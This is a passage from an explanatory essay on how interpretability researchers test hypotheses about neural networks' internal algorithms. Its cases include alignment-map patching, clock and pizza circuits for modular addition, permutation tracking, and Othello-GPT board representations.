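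Sutter, Yao and colleagues then moved activations to points all over the plane they had found with the map. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving activations along the other raised or lowered the answer by ten. When they repeated this with a genuine variable, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the inputs lay inside the regions that produced the matching verb. Removing the whole plane from Llama's activations reduced accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with 99.1% after removing random planes. The model might have compensated for the loss, but it seems more likely that it does not use this "carry" to add. It could still have a carry variable somewhere else, perhaps in nonlinear form.

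Parasite features resemble the dormant routes found in patching, but the direction that steers the output can be one the model uses all the time, so the patched state may look normal. In other cases patching produces abnormal states, and Grant and colleagues give a geometric reason. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They prove that repeated patching eventually leaves the natural region for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also found such shifts in three common methods, including the one used on Alpaca.

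Patching can shift activations away from those the network naturally produces. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate a dormant pathway. Grant and colleagues added a term to the training objective for alignment maps that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. On Alpaca, this reduced the shift without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The added term would not detect a parasite feature whose patched states already look natural.

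### Testing on unfamiliar inputs

A map built as in the theorem's proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since building it requires knowing every input in advance. This suggests testing maps on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained their nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a variable for their order.

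Generalisation is central to Geiger, Harding and Icard's account. If a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces has a variable for "these two are the same", the child should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, because the new objects only need to feed into the same variable. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to find variables in language models and could then predict how the models would do on variations of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. The models tended to be right when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used. This is strong evidence for an algorithm because a map that merely reproduced the original answers would not be expected to predict performance on new variations.

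A standard held-out test set is a much weaker test. The nonlinear maps for hierarchical equality did well on new examples of the same kind, and so did the false carry variable. Testing on new names or currencies may reveal that a map has memorised its examples, but a parasite feature could still pass this test. A direction for gender probably works for nouns that the map has never seen, and the direction that controls the verb also works. A researcher would have to examine the two directions separately, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues did with the carry, to find the connection between them.

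### Accounting for the rest of the network

Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, closer to the original theory of causal abstraction. An explanation should account for all the network's states and show that anything it leaves out makes no difference. This standard would count against Llama's apparent carry variable, because the model still carried correctly without it, so something outside the proposed explanation must be computing the carry.

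This standard is hard to apply to a large model, because nobody can test every combination of the states left out. It also doesn't obviously get around the theorem. If a map can be designed to control how the network responds to each patched state, it could probably also be designed so that the remaining coordinates respond as the algorithm requires. Requiring an explanation to account for everything is most useful when the map is also limited.

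Méloux and colleagues found that choosing explanations by simplicity or by sparsity still left more than one explanation for their networks. They also doubt that having one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

### Several descriptions of one network

A network may not have a single correct description. Some descriptions differ only in detail. For example, an algorithm that computes V₁ and does the rest in one step also fits a network that computes V₁ and V₂ separately, since it just leaves V₂ unnamed. Méloux and colleagues looked instead for explanations that conflict about the algorithm or its location. They note a similar situation in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, several explanations may be acceptable if each helps to predict or control the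 network.

How far this reply works depends on what the explanations are for. If two algorithms give the same predictions for every input and intervention that matters, choosing between them may be unnecessary. But Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that researchers usually want to know about inputs they have not tried, or about what a network will do after further training. Explanations whose predictions have matched so far can differ in both cases. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by allowing for many alignment maps between a network and an algorithm, and examining when the interpretations of two networks are equivalent.

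The algorithm with the highest IIA may not be the best explanation of a network. Suppose a network behaves like the standard equality algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different shapes as the same. The network misrepresents that pair if the standard algorithm is the right description of it, but an algorithm that includes the exception would match the network perfectly and imply no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate algorithm, for instance because it is simpler or because the wider system treats the exception as an error and tends to correct it.

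All of these tests also require a researcher to propose an algorithm first, and nobody may think of the right one. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to find the algorithm's variables without a proposal. It proves that an existing method can recover a causal abstraction if the connections between the low-level variables have a low-rank structure, which roughly means that many variables act together through a few shared factors. It tests the method on simulated systems with known answers and on a network that does arithmetic, where the results could only be judged by inspection. The method replaces the researcher's guess with an assumption about the network's structure, like the sparsity assumption in dictionaries, and its results are meaningful only if that assumption is true of the network.

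## Evidence that separates rival internal structures

If two structures both fit the evidence so far, more evidence of the same kind will probably fit both as well. To choose between them, a researcher needs a case in which they disagree. The rule has three steps:

1. Write down at least two internal structures that fit the present evidence.
2. Derive a measurement or intervention for which they predict different results.
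3. Run it.

The test can rule out only structures on the list, so one that nobody has thought of may still be a better account than the one that remains. The second step also requires hypotheses specific enough to distinguish one structure from another. "This layer handles tense" is too vague, because it predicts only that changing the layer will affect tense somehow, and almost any rival hypothesis predicts the same.

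### Silencing one half of the motor cortex

Nuo Li and colleagues followed this rule in the experiment on planned movements in mice described earlier, which they published in 2016. Hu and colleagues list three kinds of organisation that could keep a plan active in both halves of the motor cortex. Each half might sustain its own activity through local feedback, the halves might hold redundant copies of the plan, or each half might depend on the other. All three would look much the same in undisturbed mice, so more recordings from such mice would not have distinguished them.

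The simplest versions of these hypotheses disagree about what happens after a brief silencing:

| Organisation | One half silenced | Both halves silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Each half relies only on its own activity | The silenced half loses the plan | Both lose it |
| Each half needs the other | Both lose the plan | Both lose it |
| Each half has a copy and can restore the other's | The silenced half recovers | Both lose it |
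| Another brain region restores the plan | The silenced half recovers | Both recover |

The last row is an extra possibility that explains why silencing one half was not enough. Only the third row fits the experimenters' finding of recovery after silencing one half but not after silencing both. The team also cut the fibres connecting the halves and found that each half could keep up its activity alone.

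It remained unclear how a healthy half avoids picking up errors from a disturbed one. Baylor College of Medicine describes a later study in which communication between frontal regions of the mouse brain shut off when one region was disrupted, and memory was unaffected.

### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 when the modulus is 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. In the two networks they examined most closely, the embeddings arranged the numbers around circles, with the number a at

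(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59

and k is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. There are at least two ways to get from two points on a circle to their sum.

The "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had already described in a similar network, adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, since cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. Each possible answer c then gets the score

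cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest for the correct answer. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. It can do this with additions and absolute values, and an MLP can easily compute an absolute value as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The score is

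|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On an ordinary clock face, these pairs all add up to 8:

| Pair | Clock's score for 8 | Pizza's score for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is its centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the pizza algorithm cannot use one circle to distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10. A network can solve this by using several circles with different values of k.

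Both networks answered every sum correctly, so accuracy could not separate the algorithms. One network was a standard transformer. The other had constant attention, which simply adds the embeddings together and so cannot multiply them. Zhong and colleagues derived several tests from the formulas:

| Test | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Standard attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
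| Similarity of the output's gradients for the two inputs | Low | High | 33.4% | 99.4% |
| Distance irrelevance, from 0 to 1 | High | Low | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | Does not depend on a − b | Falls for some values of a − b | 100% | 91.4% |

Gradients can distinguish the two algorithms because the pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies across all pairs.

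With a single circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained about 99.2% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who had tested only the clock formula might have considered 75% a fairly good fit.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention ranging between constant and standard. The algorithm these networks learned mostly shifted from pizza to clock as attention became more flexible, though some networks may have used both. The tests left many other networks unclassified. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings, compared with about 6% to 12% of deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and nobody had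 worked out their algorithms.

### One algorithm or two?

Two later papers argue that clocks and pizzas have more in common than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

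A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to use in this way, but each circle can still narrow down the answer. On a circle with k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is too high by one scores cos(2π/59), or 0.99. On a circle with k = 17, the correct answer again scores 1, but the wrong one scores −0.24. The totals are 2 and 0.76. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network's circles are chosen at random, the number of circles needed to separate the correct answer from the others by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this growth in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention.

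This result distinguishes McCracken and colleagues' account from one in which a network uses every possible circle, as some simpler networks do. It does not distinguish clocks from pizzas, and the researchers do not suggest that it should. They compare clocks and pizzas to programs that carry out the same search with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the two kinds of network also work in the same way at the lower level, and that the clock does not occur naturally. They start from an earlier finding that the input to a typical neuron in the first MLP layer is approximately

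cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

If φ = φ′ for every neuron in a group, the neurons' inputs depend only on the sum of the two embeddings and form a flat disc, as in the pizza. If φ and φ′ are unrelated, the inputs need four dimensions and form a torus (the surface of a ring). Under the theorem's assumptions, the clock's representation is impossible.

To test this, they downloaded the trained clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For the group of neurons they examined, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation and formed a disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with standard attention and those with constant attention had very similar patterns of φ and φ′.

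Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues give reasons for caution in their appendix. Some neurons in the standard transformers also have a term that depends directly on a + b, which adding the embeddings would not produce. A pure pizza should have nearly symmetrical gradients, but the gradients of the published clock are not. When they measured gradient similarity over all inputs, they found a difference between the two kinds of attention that they rate as very strong, although no cut-off classified every network correctly.

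The evidence therefore supports a shared structure in the first MLP layer better than it supports the claim that clocks do not occur, because a small part of the variation can matter a great deal to the output. Researchers could remove the term that depends on a + b from the standard transformers. If these transformers are really pizzas, their accuracy should hardly change and their gradients should become more symmetrical. It would also help to analyse a network designed to produce a clock. The study included networks designed to produce a disc or a torus, but none designed to produce a clock, so it is hard to tell whether the method can detect one.

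### Keeping track of permutations

In the dispute about modular addition, researchers found one algorithm first and its rival later. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, instead listed four candidate algorithms before examining their networks. The networks had to track three or five objects through a series of rearrangements, or permutations, and give their order after each one.

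A sequential algorithm applies one permutation per layer. An associative algorithm combines them in groups, since

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

One layer can combine pairs of permutations, the next groups of four, and so on, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. A parallel algorithm finds every order in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. The fourth candidate, the parity-associative algorithm, first determines whether the complete rearrangement amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. This rules out half of the possible orders, and the algorithm then combines groups to find the right one among the rest.

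Each algorithm predicts what linear probes should be able to read after layer l:

| Algorithm | Positions where a probe can read the order | Positions where a probe can read the parity |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | About l | The same positions, or none |
| Parallel | All, after a fixed number of layers | All, after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | About 2ˡ | The same positions, or none |
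| Parity-associative | About 2ˡ | All, after a fixed number of layers |

After five layers, for instance, a probe should be able to read the order at about 5 positions if the network is sequential and about 32 if it is associative. To distinguish the two associative algorithms, a probe can test for the parity, since the order alone does not separate them.

Li and colleagues also derived predictions for patching. They changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the final order, and then restored the original activations from the first position up to some later one. In an associative network, information about the first permutation moves twice as far along the sequence with each layer, so the stretch they have to restore should also double. In the middle layers of a parity-associative network, if the change altered the parity, restoring part of the sequence should correct everything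 about the answer except its parity.

Most of the trained networks matched one of the two associative algorithms, and none matched the sequential or parallel one. Probing and patching always gave the same result about which associative algorithm a network resembled. When Li and colleagues patched the middle layers of the parity-associative networks, the wrong answers had the wrong parity, as predicted. This error pattern is more informative than a fall in accuracy, which many kinds of damage could cause.

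As sequences got longer, parity-associative networks still tracked the parity accurately at lengths where they had begun to get the order wrong, whereas in associative networks both failed together. Associative networks generally performed better on long sequences. Only parity-associative networks had attention heads that picked out the odd permutations, which a network could count to find the parity.

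Networks with the same design and starting weights sometimes learned different algorithms when only the order of the training examples changed. Findings about one network may therefore not apply to another. Li and colleagues also found that training Pythia models on parity first made them learn the parity-associative algorithm, even if they had previously tended to learn the other one.

The paper describes the predicted patterns as necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a given algorithm, since another algorithm could produce the same patterns. The step that finds the order once the parity is known is still poorly understood. The paper also leaves open whether language models use either algorithm to follow events in ordinary text.

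### A board or many local rules

Othello is played with black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that a line of the opponent's discs is trapped between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being told the rules or shown the board.

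There are at least three accounts of how such a network might work:

- It works out what is on each square and applies the rules to the whole board.
- It has many local rules, each of which recognises one pattern that makes a move legal.
- It has learned which moves tend to follow which sequences, and has no representation of the board.

In the first probing experiments, linear probes that classified each square of the board as black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time, while nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer. A disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is, just as the answer in the earlier example depended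 on whether two units differed. A linear probe cannot read such a combination. The network had a simple code for the board, but it recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move rather than the disc's colour.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned similar features of the board. They consider this much stronger evidence for a board model. The similarity makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to one network, but applying local rules also requires knowing what is on each square, so the first two accounts both predict it.

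Interventions are better evidence against the third account. *Emergent World Representations* changed Othello-GPT's activations to match a different board while leaving the list of moves as it was. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. A network that relied only on the sequence of moves would not be expected to change its predictions in this orderly way. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes similar interventions at each layer using linear probes. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that changing one layer had some effect but changing several worked better, and suggests that the network builds up its representation of the board over several layers while already using it.

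Other researchers found local rules. Lin and colleagues described a neuron in an early layer that marks three squares as the opponent's if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules systematically by training decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

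To test whether the network uses these rules, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square that could make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They ablated the neurons that respond to one of the patterns. If those neurons contribute to legality in general, the ablation should impair the network's recognition of the move equally for both patterns. If they implement a local rule, it should do more harm when the pattern they respond to makes the move legal.

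| Squares tested | Result of the ablation | Move legal through the targeted pattern | Move legal through the other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | Average fall in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| All 60 | Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 48 outside the centre | Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| 48 outside the centre | Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |

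The difference supports the local rules. But the network usually still gave the move a substantial probability, so Singh and colleagues conclude that the network must have other ways to recognise legal moves. They also mention work by Maar describing circuits for changing disc colour that do not seem to follow local rules.

These results suggest that the first two accounts are partly compatible. The early layers of Othello-GPT seem to build a representation of the board, at least partly with local rules, while layers 5 and 6 use further local rules to find legal moves. The remaining disagreement is about how closely the local rules together match the rules of the game, and rare positions might help to settle it. If the network has a separate detector for each pattern, it should make more mistakes when a move is legal only through a pattern that was rare in training, even if probes can still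 read the board correctly.

### Testing whether the board is coherent

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why legal next moves are weak evidence that a model represents the board. Its example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that chooses a column at random suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

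Two proposed tests use longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, the model should recognise a continuation that is legal after only one of them. In the game with seven columns, the random model fails to distinguish any two positions.

When transformers were trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and their activations seemed to encode the taxi's location. But a map reconstructed from the routes the models allowed had streets running in impossible directions, and the models performed poorly on detours.

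In Othello, the result depended on the training data, according to the summary by Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) in *From States to Dynamics*. A model trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another, although both led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became illegal. A model trained on random legal games did not have these problems. Human players rarely reach most of the possible positions, so a model can do well on their games with rules that fail in other positions. There may therefore be no single answer to whether transformers trained on Othello have a board model.

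In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what sequence models learn easily by training them further on small artificial datasets. For Othello, they could give each board a random label, 0 or 1, and show the model only some examples. A model that organises its knowledge around the board should then give the same label to different sequences that lead to the same board, but should not systematically give different boards the same label. The Othello models instead tended to label boards alike if they had the same legal next moves.

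This result is evidence against the board being the main thing these models carry over to new tasks, but it is weaker evidence about how they predict moves. A network could compute the board in its middle layers and keep mostly the legal moves in its last layers, where they might be easiest to use in further training. The study's test also changes the network's weights, whereas an intervention on activations leaves them fixed.

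Cao and colleagues looked for signs of illegal moves inside the original kind of Othello-GPT. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves, and could also detect whether a move used an occupied square, failed to trap any discs or was out of turn. The distance the activations moved from one turn to the next, which can be measured without labels, detected illegal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68, or 0.75 with the best SAE. Either a board model or a set of local rules could produce these signals, and Cao and colleagues leave the causal question to future work.

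### The same picture from different interiors

When two networks give the same output for every possible input, no test of their normal outputs can tell them apart. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studied small networks that produce a picture by calculating each pixel's colour from its coordinates.

Two networks could draw the same symmetrical face in different ways. One might use each pixel's distance from the vertical midline to draw an eye, which would therefore appear on both sides. The other might draw the left and right eyes with separate units. Changing a weight that controls eye size would resize both eyes in the first network but only one in the second.

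Kumar and colleagues compared networks from Picbreeder, a website where people "bred" pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting, with networks trained by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing certain single weights opened the mouth or closed an eye and left the rest of the skull recognisable. In the network trained by gradient descent, comparable changes tended to distort several parts at once. They call the first kind of organisation unified and factored. They call the second fractured, because it calculates the same thing in several places, and entangled, because it mixes things that could vary separately.

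The comparison shows that networks producing identical pictures can have different internal structures. It is less clear why the structures differed, since the networks had such different histories, or how often large networks are organised in the second way. The test also relied on a person to judge whether a change was meaningful. In a stricter version, researchers would predict in advance which pixels each weight should affect, and check that the others stay the same.

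### Networks with a known structure

In all these cases, researchers had to test a hypothesis and a method at the same time. They can test the method separately on a network whose structure they know. *Tracr*, by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program might count how often each token occurs or sort a list. Since the compiler sets where each variable is stored, researchers can check whether a method finds it there.

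Compiled networks are unusually tidy, in that Tracr normally gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, while trained networks may store variables in overlapping directions. Singh and colleagues also point out that building a network by hand does not reveal how networks learn to solve tasks naturally. As a compromise, *InterpBench*, by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), provides transformers trained by gradient descent to follow a known circuit. The training objective favours networks in which interventions on the circuit have the effects expected from a chosen program, and changes to components outside the circuit do not affect the output. The resulting weights and activations look more like those of ordinary networks than those of compiled networks do.

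When a method fails on a network with a known circuit, it has missed or misdescribed something that is certainly there. Success shows that the method can find this kind of structure in this form. Researchers can also measure how often it reports components that do not belong to the circuit. The error rate may differ in an ordinary language model, which may have many overlapping circuits, backup pathways or no tidy algorithm. InterpBench may also favour methods that rely on interchange interventions, because its networks were trained with similar interventions.

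The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied was a test of this kind too, and standard methods did badly on it. But a known structure is most useful for choosing between hypotheses when researchers build both rivals. For example, before relying on a test to separate clocks from pizzas, they could build one network of each type, with the same accuracy, and add noise or make their variables overlap. If the test cannot tell these networks apart, its result on a trained network is weak evidence for either structure.

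### Ranking the evidence

Evidence is stronger when it would have come out differently under more of the plausible rivals. The table puts common kinds of evidence in rough order, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it helps to rule out | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out inputs | The probe or map only memorised its examples | An untrained network would do as well |
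| Matched baselines | The words, their positions or the architecture explain the result | The network never uses the information |
| Targeted intervention | Changing this state makes no difference to the output | The change worked through a dormant route, or altered something else |
| Off-target predictions | The intervention caused general damage or changed several properties | Another algorithm uses the same variables |
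| Novel predictions | The explanation fits only results that researchers already knew | A rival makes the same new prediction |
| Derivation from the weights | Any account that gets the network's calculation wrong on the inputs covered | Another description of the same calculation |

An off-target prediction is about what should stay the same. It is a harder test than a targeted intervention because many kinds of damage can change an answer, but few change, for example, only its parity. A novel prediction can be a harder test still if it is precise and would be surprising under the rival hypotheses. For example, researchers derived a fractal from the theory of belief states before they looked for it. This ranking is only approximate, because a vague prediction about new data may rule out less than a well-designed intervention.

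A derivation from the weights comes last because it can cover cases that nobody has tested. In modular addition, there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers to check for a modulus of 59, but the formulas also predict the effects of changing the embeddings. Such derivations usually involve approximations. The simplest version of the pizza relies on

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

which can be wrong by up to about 0.17, and the circuits that Zhong and colleagues found in trained networks were more complicated. A researcher has to show that errors of this size cannot change the answer.

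Even an exact derivation may not settle how to divide a calculation into steps, as the enumeration of explanations for XOR showed. A complete derivation for a large language model is also far beyond what anyone can currently write down and check by hand. Researchers therefore have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence, which is most useful when each kind rules out a rival explanation that the others do not.
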